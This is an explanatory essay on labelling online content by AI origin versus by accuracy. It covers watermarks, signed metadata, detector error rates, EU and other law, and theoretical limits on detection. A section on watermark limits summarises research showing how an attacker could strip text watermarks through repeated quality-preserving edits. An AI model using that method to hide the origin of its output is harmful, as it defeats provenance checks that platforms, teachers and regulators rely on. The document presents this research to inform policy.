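# Labelling what content says or labelling whether AI made it

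## What the two kinds of label are

Social media platforms, news sites and AI companies attach notices to texts, pictures and videos to help people judge them. An origin label is a notice about how an item was made, such as "AI-generated". A content label is a notice about the item itself, including its topic, its claims, whether evidence supports them and what context is missing. Instagram's "AI info" tag is an origin label, while a fact-checker's warning on a false post is a content label. Community Notes on X are also content labels. Volunteer contributors write these short texts, and X displays them once raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

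Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has pushed platforms and lawmakers towards origin labels. They usually argue that people should know when AI made a realistic fake, because it can mislead them. Content labels address the deception directly, and language models can now draft them much faster than human fact-checkers can.

Suppose someone posts an AI-generated image of a flooded high street with the caption "Our town this morning", when the town has not flooded. An origin label on this post would read "AI-generated". A reader who trusts it knows the picture is not a photograph, but still does not know whether the town flooded, since people also illustrate real events with generated pictures. A content label might read: "The town's river gauge shows a normal level today, and local news outlets report no flood." A reader who trusts that label knows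 the caption is false, but may never learn where the picture came from.

If the poster had instead used a news photograph of a flood in another country five years ago, the caption would be just as false and the content label would hardly change, but there would be no AI origin to disclose. If the river really had burst its banks and a resident without a photograph had generated one, the caption would be true and the label "AI-generated" would be accurate.

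Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy brief from MIT, trace the difference to two goals that a labelling programme can have. A process goal is to tell viewers how somebody made or edited an item, whatever effect the item has on them. An impact goal is to lower the chance that the item misleads them, whatever tools its maker used. Their examples vary in both respects:

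| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | A generated video of events that never happened | Real footage that a person spliced together to present it out of context |
| Not misleading | Digital art from a text prompt | A photograph with adjusted brightness and contrast |

An accurate origin label separates the columns, and an accurate content label can separate the rows. Wittenberg and colleagues also expect the two goals to need different handling. An origin label needs a neutral tone and should probably leave a post's ranking in the feed alone, because much AI-made material is harmless or useful. A label for misleading material is deliberately negative, and a platform that applies one may want to show the post to fewer people. The researchers also worry that if people learn to expect a label on AI-made pictures, they may trust any picture without one, including the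 old news photograph in the flood example. The researchers call this possibility the implied authenticity effect. They concede that in 2023 there was little direct evidence on labels for AI-made media, so their framework helps mainly with deciding what a label is for.

The columns are also less tidy than they look in the table. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label that ended up on genuine photographs because photographers had retouched them with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. After complaints, Meta renamed it "AI info" (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). The European Union's optional icons distinguish "AI generated" work, which AI produced entirely apart from the prompt, from "AI modified" work, which is existing material partly altered with AI. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) argues that beauty filters, AI-written captions and extended backgrounds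 still need finer categories than real and fake.

### How a platform finds out that AI made something

Platforms often just ask uploaders whether AI made the content. Honest people say so, but people who use AI to deceive have good reason not to. The technical alternatives are watermarks, signed metadata and detectors.

A watermark is a pattern that an AI system puts into an item it generates. People cannot perceive the pattern, but software with the right key or tool can read it. The pattern sits in the pixel values of a picture and usually in the word choices of a text, which the system shifts slightly in a way that only the key reveals. Because the pattern is part of the item, it stays when someone copies and pastes the text, and it may survive some editing. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page about its Claude language models, explains that a mark indicates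 that Claude processed the text, though Claude may only have translated or proofread what a person wrote. It adds that a missing mark does not rule out Claude's involvement, since the passage may be too short to hold one, or someone may have paraphrased it.

Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. The program that makes or edits the file writes the record and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check who signed it and whether it has been tampered with since. The main standard is C2PA, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and users see its records under the name Content Credentials. The record can include the AI system's name, the company behind it, the time and the kind of edit. But the record is separate from the content, so a screenshot or format conversion loses it, and text pasted into a chat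 window has no file to carry it.

A detector is software that looks for statistical regularities in an item and returns a score or a probability. It is usually a model trained on many human-made and AI-made examples. Someone then has to choose the score above which an item counts as AI-made. A detector doesn't need a mark in the item or the cooperation of any AI company, but its result is always an estimate.

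Watermarks and metadata records are meant for machines to read, and a file can carry both without any viewer seeing a label. For a label to appear, the platform has to read the mark, decide what it means and display a notice.

### How a machine labels what a post claims

A content labeller is a program, today usually a language model, that reads an item and either picks labels from a fixed list or writes a short text. The item alone can be enough to label a topic ("elections") or a persuasion technique ("appeal to fear"). To label claims, the program also has to find the checkable statements, search news reports, official records and earlier fact-checks for evidence, compare it with each statement, and write a verdict or a note, preferably with sources. For the flood post, it would identify the implied claim that this town flooded this morning, look up the river gauge and the local news,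 and draft the note quoted above.

The program may pick a side issue instead of the main claim, miss the one source that matters, or misread it. There may be no source yet for an event that happened an hour ago. Before language models, platforms had slower ways of producing such labels. Wittenberg and colleagues list professional fact-checkers, ratings by crowds of users, and machine-learning classifiers.

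### Error rates and prevalence

Detectors and content labellers are both tests, so the same error rates apply to both. The false positive rate is the share of items without a property that the test wrongly flags as having it. For an AI detector, this is the share of human-written texts flagged as AI-written. The false negative rate is the share of items with the property that the test misses. How far to trust a single flag depends on both rates and on prevalence, the share of all items that have the property.

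Take a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts (a false negative rate of 10%) and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Run it on 10,000 texts, of which 10% are AI-written:

- Of the 1,000 AI-written texts, it flags 900.
- Of the 9,000 human-written texts, it flags 90.
- It has raised 990 flags, and 900 of them, about 91%, are right.

If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts and only 5% of the 10,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 450 of the 500 AI-written texts and 475 of the 9,500 human ones. Only about 49% of its 925 flags are right, so a flagged text is slightly more likely to be human-written than AI-written.

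In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *n* the false negative rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*p*(1 − *n*) / [*p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

With *n* at 10%, as in both examples, the formula gives:

| Share of texts that are AI-written | Flags that are right, if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts | Flags that are right, if it wrongly flags 5% |
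|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 49% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 25% | 97% | 86% |

A vendor can truthfully say that its detector catches 90% of AI text, and a teacher or moderator can still find that half the texts it flags were written by people. The same problem affects content labels, such as those marking false claims. A labeller that wrongly marks 5% of true posts as false does a lot of damage on a platform where nearly all posts are true.

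### How much online content is AI-made

The prevalence to use in that formula depends on the setting. In June 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits platforms, examined the top Instagram and TikTok search results for common hashtags unrelated to AI. Roughly 25% of the posts contained AI-generated material, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The share may be different among all uploads or among the posts people actually watch, and the figure does not carry over to written articles. If it is roughly right for those search results, the bottom row of the table applies to them, and most flags from even a fairly inaccurate detector would be correct. For texts by people who seldom use AI, the top row is the better guide.

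Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite a study that deals more directly with misleading posts. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos examined five years of X posts that had received Community Notes, and found that about 11% of the notes referred to AI generation. Part of that period predates today's image generators. The real share of AI-made material was probably higher than 11%, because a contributor can correct a false caption without mentioning how the picture was made. Even so, AI origin was apparently not the main problem with most of the posts that contributors chose to correct.

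Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million reports under "Synthetic Media" in the database where EU law requires them to explain their moderation decisions. Sekwenz cautions that this total does not measure how common synthetic media are. One item can have several reports, and the total depends on how each platform fills in the form.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that offer generative systems, must label their output with detectable, machine-readable marks; systems already on the market had until 2 December. Deployers, those who use AI professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Fines go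 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a realistic image of something that could plausibly exist as a deepfake if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to its likely audience. The flood picture would qualify, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. A private person who posts the flood picture for no professional purpose does not have to disclose that AI made it, though the provider of the image generator still has to mark the file.

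The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to show compliance. By 18 November 2026 the Commission listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its drafters found no single marking technique sufficient, so signatories generally put both signed metadata and a watermark into images, audio, video and document files. Plain text gets only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Detectors that work without marks are optional because the drafters did not think them mature enough. The drafters also state that the visible label is meant to tell people that content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy, which makes it a process label in the MIT brief's terms.

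Platforms that only host other people's posts fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example to elections or public health. The measures they can take, listed in Article 35(1), include prominent markings on deceptive generated or manipulated images, audio and video (point k). Rijsbosch and colleagues describe this as a clear expectation but not a direct duty. The provision covers more than the AI Act because it applies to fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software. It would still not cover the old flood photograph with the new caption, since nobody generated or manipulated the picture.

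China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. According to Rijo's summary, they require both a visible label and a metadata label on AI-generated images, audio and video. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative systems to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool that detects them. Like the European provisions, these rules concern whether AI made the content, and none of them requires anyone to tell readers whether a caption is true.

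## Arguments about what each kind of label can tell a reader

An origin label is evidence about whether a post is true only to the extent that the share made with AI differs between false posts and true ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are false, and the label appears on every AI-made post and no others. If AI made half of the false posts and a tenth of the true ones, the label appears on 100 false posts and 80 true ones, so 56% of labelled posts are false. If AI made 90% of the false posts and 80% of the true ones, the label appears on 180 false posts and 640 true ones, so 22% of labelled posts are false, barely more than the 20% of all posts that are false.

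| AI-made share of false posts | AI-made share of true posts | Posts with a label | False, if labelled | False, if unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 180 | 56% | 12% |
| 90% | 80% | 820 | 22% | 11% |

In the second case the missing label is the better clue. Only 180 posts lack one and 20 of those are false, so a reader who sees no label can lower the estimated chance that a post is false from 20% to 11%. But this depends on every AI-made post having its label. If only half of the AI-made posts are labelled, and true and false ones are equally likely to be, then 590 posts have no label and 110 of them are false, so a missing label lowers the estimate only to 19%.

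Before a reader checks for a label, the odds that a post is false are 1 to 4. An AI label multiplies those odds by the share of false posts that are AI-made divided by the share of true posts that are AI-made. This ratio is 5 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. If everyone comes to use AI as an ordinary tool, the ratio will move towards 1 and the label will stop helping readers judge whether a post is true, however accurately it identifies the post's origin.

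Deceivers can also push the ratio below 1 by removing labels. Suppose that in the first case the people who post AI-made falsehoods remove nine in ten of their labels, while honest users keep theirs. The label now appears on 10 false posts and 80 true ones. A labelled post is false 11% of the time and an unlabelled one 21% of the time, so a reader who trusts labelled posts less than unlabelled ones is wrong to do so.

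An origin label is a poor test for falsehood in both cases. In the first, it misses 50% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In the second, it misses only 10% of false posts but wrongly flags 80% of true ones. A content labeller that missed 10% of false posts and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones would flag 220 of the same 1,000 posts, and 180 of those (82%) would be false. These error rates are invented, and whether real labellers come close to them would have to be measured.

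### Mixed work and the stigma of "synthetic"

Germani and Spitale (2026), ethicists at the University of Zurich, make a different argument against origin labels in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*. They accept hidden watermarks as a way for platforms to trace bulk output, but they object to turning the watermark into a visible tag on a single work. Such a tag can only mark a work as AI-generated or not, and they think most creative and scholarly work done with AI doesn't fit clearly into either category.

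Germani and Spitale give the example of an artist who generates a first concept with AI and then paints over it by hand. If the watermark survives, the finished picture is labelled "AI-generated" and the artist's labour goes unrecorded. If the painting destroys the watermark, the picture passes as wholly human. Watermark signals do not fade in proportion to the editing, so neither result shows how much of the work the person did. Germani and Spitale also describe a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while its editors choose, rewrite and check. They ask which of those layers a label would describe. They also discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici wrote with ChatGPT and Claude and published under an invented name. Colamedici said afterwards that nobody could clearly separate who had written what.

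Germani and Spitale also argue that a visible tag invites readers to treat synthetic content as false. Disinformation depends on an intention to deceive, which people can have with or without AI, and a generated animation of medical data can be accurate and useful. If audiences discount everything with a tag, health educators who disclose their use of AI will lose trust, while liars who hide it will not. Germani and Spitale expect some people to stop using AI tools for good purposes as a result. Experiments on whether readers confuse synthetic with false are covered later.

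They go too far in claiming that a work's synthetic nature is no guide to its accuracy. In the first case above it is quite informative, but only as a statistical inference about a group of posts, which applies equally to the 80 accurate ones. Their comparison with ordinary tools, that nobody labels a photograph "camera-generated" or a document "Microsoft-Word-generated", is weaker. People accept a photograph as a record of a scene because light from the scene made it, and a generated picture has no such connection.

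Germani and Spitale answer two objections to their case. The first is that labels deter deception, but they argue that labels mostly put off careless users, while stigmatising honest work and lending false confidence to unmarked content. The second is that the public wants to know when AI was used, but they argue that people really want to know what kind of use it was and who checked the result. They therefore recommend a short written disclosure (for instance, that AI helped with editing and the authors reviewed everything) and teaching people to judge sources and spot manipulation. They do not propose content labels written by machines. Their disclosure is a more detailed origin label, and it relies on the author's honesty as much as an upload tick-box does. They concede that it cannot scale to billions of items.

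### How much AI makes something "AI-generated"

Lawmakers need to define clearly which uses of AI require a mark, because companies have to know whether the duty applies. Under the EU's AI Act, providers need not mark output when the system only assists with "standard editing" or does not substantially alter the material a user put in, or its meaning. The law firm Covington, summarising draft guidelines on these duties, listed grammar correction, spellchecking, noise reduction and minor colour adjustments as exempt. It listed translations, summaries, object removal, altered faces and colourised black-and-white pictures as needing a mark. The Society for Computers and Law's news item *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that the final guidelines still exempt spelling and grammar correction, and that they cover partly generated text.

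The draft's list is based on how much the AI changed, not on how far a viewer could be misled. Under it, a faithful translation of a flood warning needs a mark, and removing a litter bin from a holiday photo falls into the same category, object removal, as removing a person from a picture of a crime scene. Sekwenz argues that the better question is whether AI materially changes the communicative status of the content, meaning roughly what an audience takes it to be. That test would distinguish the two removals. To apply it, however, someone has to work out what the picture conveys and whether the edit matters to it, so the origin label would depend on the kind of judgement that a content label requires.

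Article 50 exempts human-reviewed text, so a reader cannot conclude from a missing label that a person wrote an article. According to the European Commission, Article 50 is meant to reduce impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale. The law therefore uses a process label to pursue what is partly an impact goal. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU ultimately decides where the threshold lies.

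### Where origin is the question

Origin labels can still be useful, because readers and institutions often need to know something other than whether a claim is true. The clearest case is an image offered as evidence. If the town in the flood example did flood, the caption is true, but a generated picture adds no support to it. A reader who knows that the picture is generated can set it aside and look for other evidence. An origin label can matter most in the first hour, before reporters arrive or anyone publishes a gauge reading. By then, the file already contains a watermark or signed record if the generator added one.

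A scammer who uses a cloned voice to ask a parent for money may make no claim that a fact-checker could look up. The deception is about who is speaking, and a notice that software made the voice exposes it. In mass automated posting, every message may be a harmless opinion, but together the messages mislead readers about how many people hold it. A label on the content of any single post would miss this. Germani and Spitale agree that watermarks suit bot networks, spam and other high-volume streams.

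Other cases have little to do with truth. In one form of royalty fraud, someone uploads thousands of generated songs to a streaming service and uses bots to play them, which draws money from a pool that musicians share. A sudden mass of generated tracks from one account gives the service a reason to investigate. A school essay can be correct in every line without showing a teacher what the pupil can do. Companies that train language models want to know which web pages earlier models wrote, since training on too much of that output can degrade a new model. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) lists filtering training data, checking homework and tracing the source of an exact text or image among the uses that watermarks have even if a determined person could remove them.

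Several of these uses don't require a visible label, because the teacher, the streaming service and the training team can read a hidden mark. The case for origin marks is therefore stronger than the case for showing "AI-generated" to every reader.

### Who decides what is misleading

Whether an AI system produced a picture is a fact about the past, even if the threshold for labelling it is arguable. Deciding whether a post is misleading often requires judgement, which an origin label leaves to the reader. For example, if a real photograph of a real flood is captioned "The council ignored the warnings", a labeller has to decide what counts as a warning and what counts as ignoring one. A "missing context" label is harder still to apply, because every post leaves out nearly everything and somebody has to choose which omission matters. The platform, government or AI company running the labeller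 then applies that choice to millions of posts. Critics object that this makes one organisation the judge of truth.

The categories also reflect the views of the people who built them. Sekwenz cites research on classifying sexism and misogyny, which found that annotators' attitudes affect the labels they assign and that models trained on those labels can reproduce the differences. Sekwenz also cites a study of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok. Of the videos that researchers checked by hand, 37.3% were benign but had a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none. Mislabelling on this scale can reduce the audience for people's accurate posts, so Sekwenz wants platforms to explain each label and let users appeal. The same applies to false accusations of using AI.

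The truth may also be unknown while a post is spreading. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) defines automated fact-checking as deciding whether a statement is true with respect to some given evidence. An hour after the alleged flood, that evidence might be a single out-of-date weather report. If the labeller waits, many people see the post without a label. It could instead write "no source confirms this", which is honest, but many readers may take it to mean "false". If the river did burst its banks, the label has then steered those readers away from a true warning.

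Finally, readers may defer to the labeller and stop checking for themselves. Deference is reasonable when the labeller is reliable, but its mistakes then mislead everyone at once and in the same direction. Readers may also assume that an unlabelled post has been checked. If a labeller examines few posts and catches only 20 of the 200 false ones, without mislabelling any true ones, 18% of the remaining posts are still false. Incomplete content labels can therefore mislead readers in much the same way as incomplete origin labels.

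Careful design partly answers this objection. A note such as "the river gauge shows a normal level today", with a link, gives readers a fact they can check and leaves the verdict to them. *In Crowd Veritas* reports that people are far less likely to trust an automated decision that comes without an explanation. Community Notes moves the decision from one organisation to raters who usually disagree with each other. Someone still decides which posts to examine and which fact is relevant, so the objection remains, but it is much stronger against a verdict on the council than against a note about the gauge.

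### Two limits on tests for origin

The objections so far assume that the labels are accurate. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how accurately any detector can judge origin from the text alone. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between AI text and human text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

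They measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For every detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

It also follows that a detector's catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The table applies both limits.

| TV between AI and human text | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch if it wrongly flags 1% of human texts |
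|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

A detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones is therefore possible only if the two kinds of text differ a great deal. The theorem needs no assumption about language models, but the pessimistic conclusion assumes that better models produce text closer to human text, so that the total variation distance (TV) shrinks over time. Sadasivan and colleagues found this in toy data and in rough estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, but they acknowledge that the true distance is extremely hard to measure. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the limit using another measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). Since TV can be no larger than √(KL/2), any detector's performance falls to chance as KL approaches zero.

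TV may not shrink for the text people usually read. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and clear, and a chatbot's default style could stay recognisable even as its writing improves. But someone who wants to avoid detection can train or instruct a model to imitate a particular group of writers, and the theorem also applies to that model and those writers. A watermark is designed to make a model's output unlike human text, which can raise the limit close to 1.

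Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit is too gloomy because a detector often has more than one sample. If it sees *n* independent samples from the same source, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections of *n* texts, and that distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. At a TV of 0.1, one sample allows an AUROC of only about 0.6, but enough samples allow detection as reliable as anyone likes. If δ is the TV for a single sample and ε is the desired AUROC, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

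(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

If AI text becomes twice as close to human text, a detector needs about four times as many samples. Detection becomes impossible only if the two sources are identical.

The two results are compatible because they concern different situations, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents them side by side. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a social media account with a long history of posts, and they also show that detection improves with the length of a text. A platform labelling one short post cannot use either advantage unless it judges the whole account. Even then, the assumption of a single source fails if the owner writes half the posts and generates the rest.

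The other limit concerns watermarks. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as a few altered words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker has two things:

- a way to judge whether a changed output is still as good an answer to the original prompt;
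- a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, repeated many times, lead to a more or less random choice among all the good answers.

The attacker does not need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the company uses, and can have a much weaker model than the company's. The final text only has to answer the prompt as well as the original did, so its meaning can differ. A pupil could end up with a different essay that would get the same grade, and someone who prompted a model for a post announcing a flood could end up with a different post announcing the flood. Zhang and colleagues argue that stronger models will make both of the attack's assumptions easier to satisfy.

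Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both of the theorem's assumptions on text and found that neither held well. Even after long runs of edits, up to 1,000 single-word changes, language models could tell which of two starting texts an edited version came from in all 4,555 tests, so the edits had not come near a random choice among good answers. The best automated judge of quality scored 77% against human verdicts on a measure that counts both kinds of error, so mistakes could build up over a long attack. The theorem still holds, but in 2025 an attacker could not easily meet its conditions. More capable models may since have narrowed that gap, and attack tests are still needed to measure how often real attacks succeed.

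### Whether content labellers face a comparable limit

Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem limits how well a detector can tell AI text from human text, but it holds for any two sources of text, so it also applies to telling false statements from true ones. "The gauge reads two metres" and "the gauge reads three metres" differ by one word, and either can be true on different days. A program that sees only the sentence has almost no information about whether it is true, so the limit on its performance is close to chance.

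Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that stylistic analysis could identify machine-written text but could not separate legitimate uses of a language model from uses that introduced false information. The models wrote in the same style in both cases, unlike people, whose style changes when they try to deceive. This also counts against using AI detectors to identify false content.

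*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a more recent method, which looks for a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones as the model processes them. The method works when a claim's wording is enough to judge it, but it cannot recover verdicts that depend on outside evidence. The paper calls this an inherent limitation of reading the claim alone.

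A content labeller can also use evidence from outside the claim. Given the sentence about the gauge and today's official reading, it can easily tell whether the sentence is true, because the reading adds information that the sentence lacks. The theorem still applies to such pairs, but how tight the limit is depends on the evidence. Better imitation of human writing does not tighten it, since even a perfect imitation of a worried resident does not change the level of the river. A deceiver has to choose claims that nobody can check yet, or plant false evidence for the labeller to find. A detector, by contrast, may have no other evidence to consult if the text is unmarked and human and AI writing are nearly alike.

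*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an impossibility theorem for content labellers. A hallucination is a fluent but false output. In the paper's abstract model, every statement is either true or false, and a detector sees an endless supply of examples and must eventually decide correctly whether a language model ever produces false statements. The paper proves that if all the examples are true statements, then for most collections of possible worlds no detector can succeed, even with unlimited computing power. Roughly, this is because a statement missing from the examples might be false or might just not have come up yet. If the examples also include false statements marked as false, a detector can succeed for every countable collection of worlds.

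The model differs greatly from a platform's daily work. It sets no deadline for reaching the right answer, covers a language model's whole output instead of one post, and leaves out statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. It also assumes that the training examples are already marked true or false and that the markings are always correct. On a real platform, fact-checkers, raters or other experts have to mark those examples, so the dispute over who decides what is misleading applies to the labeller's training too.

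## Tests of watermarks and signed metadata

The proof by Zhang and colleagues concerns an attacker who tries to remove a watermark. Most marked text and pictures are never attacked, but people quote, edit, translate and re-save them. Companies can measure how well a watermark survives these changes, and most of the published figures come from companies testing their own products.

### How a text watermark works

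A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only the random draw. In its simplest form it has four steps:

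1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number, the seed.
2. From the seed it computes a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate token. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
3. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one of the two at random.
4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key recomputes the seeds and scores and takes the average. It does not need the language model.

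Suppose a model has written "After the storm the river was" and gives "high" a probability of 86% and "swollen" 14%. The two draws produce "high" twice 74% of the time, "swollen" twice 2% of the time, and one of each 24% of the time. The scores can affect the choice only when the candidates differ. Over many contexts, the key gives each word the higher score equally often, so "high" wins half of the mixed draws and its total is 74% + 12% = 86%, the same as without the watermark.

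The watermark shows up only in the scores. When the candidates are the same word, its score is a coin toss and averages 0.50. When they differ, the winner scores 0 only if both candidates do, so it averages 0.75. Overall the average is 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.56. In general, if the candidate words have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average score is

0.5 + ¼ × (1 − *p*₁² − *p*₂² − …).

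Unmarked text averages 0.50, because the key had no part in choosing its words. The detector therefore has to work out whether a text's average is too high for chance. With *n* scored words, the average typically varies by about 0.5/√*n*, and the z-value expresses the excess in units of that size:

z = (average − 0.50) / (0.5/√*n*).

About 1% of unmarked texts exceed a z-value of 2.33 by luck, so a detector with that threshold has a false positive rate of 1%. If marked text averages 0.56, the results are:

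| Scored words | Typical z-value of marked text | Marked texts that the detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 200 | 1.7 | 26% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 93% |

Real systems do better than this toy version. Dathathri and colleagues generally ran a knockout tournament of 30 rounds, each with its own scores, so every token supplied 30 scores instead of one. Later rounds add less evidence because each round narrows the choice of tokens. The strength of the evidence still depends on the text's length and how much choice the model had, and four kinds of text are short or leave the model little choice.

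Watermarks are hard to detect in short text. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) shows a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily have been different. In the watermarked version, seven of those eight match the key. Unmarked text would match on seven or more about 3.5% of the time by chance, so this score would not meet a 1% false-positive threshold.

In factual text the model is often nearly certain of the next word. If it gives the most likely word a probability of 99%, the average score is only 0.505, and 1,000 words yield a z-value of 0.3. Reaching a z-value of 3.8 would take about 147,000 such words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia". Code has the same problem because a different symbol can break the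 program, although programmers' comments allow more choice of words.

Nearly all of a proofread text is the writer's own. If Claude freely chose 50 of its 1,000 words, the average score would be 0.503 and the z-value 0.2.

Better models may also leave weaker watermarks. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further.

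### Tests of quality and detection

A company will not mark its output if users notice a drop in quality, so Dathathri and colleagues tested whether they do. They randomly assigned some live queries from Google's Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model, and an equal number to the same model without a watermark. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model and were well within what chance would produce. The rates reflect only users who clicked a thumb, but a loss of quality large enough to annoy people would probably have shown up.

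They also ran a smaller controlled test, in which raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark slowed a small model by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token.

Watermarked answers lose some variety. With one key, the same preceding words always produce the same scores, so repeated answers to one prompt are more alike than they would be without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues found this for SynthID-Text and for an older method, Gumbel sampling. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes a remedy in which the software picks one of many sets of keys at random for each request, and the detector accounts for all the sets.

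Dathathri and colleagues compared how well SynthID-Text and Gumbel sampling watermarks could be detected in text from three small open models, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. For answers of the same length, the SynthID-Text detector caught more of the marked ones, especially when the models had little choice of words. When the detector was also allowed to decline to judge uncertain texts, it caught 95% of the marked texts it did judge, still at 1% false positives.

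OpenAI has since published detection rates for its own method, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as substantially lower. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that textGrain's explicit budget, which trades the strength of the signal against the randomness of the model's word choice, reduces repetitive text but makes the watermark harder to detect.

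Mistral reports that its method detected 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that it did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain at settings that reduced variety by the same amount. OpenAI stated that textGrain matched or exceeded the methods OpenAI had tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. The two companies tested different models and text lengths, so their detection rates are not directly comparable.

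The lower false positive rate matters more than a few extra percentage points of detection. If 5% of the texts checked carry the company's mark, about 81% of flags would be right with OpenAI's figures for 200 tokens, and about 98% with Mistral's lowest figure. The 5% is the share of texts from one company's marked models, which will usually be smaller than the share from AI in general.

### Who marks text in 2026, and who can check it

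Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. It also released the SynthID-Text code, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. Other developers can use the code with their own keys, but only someone with Google's key can use it to check Gemini's text.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe, and has added it to many models released before the EU deadline. Six of those models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control the randomness of word choice.

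Mistral switched on its marking on 2 December 2026, according to its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. In its Vibe app, the marking also covers other companies' models that Mistral hosts. OpenAI began more cautiously, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

| Company | Where the text watermark is on | Who can check text | Who can check files |
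|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, everywhere | Approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities | Anyone |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users, in a rollout that began in October; optional for developers worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Anyone, for images and audio |
| Mistral | Vibe; optional for developers | Anyone | Anyone |

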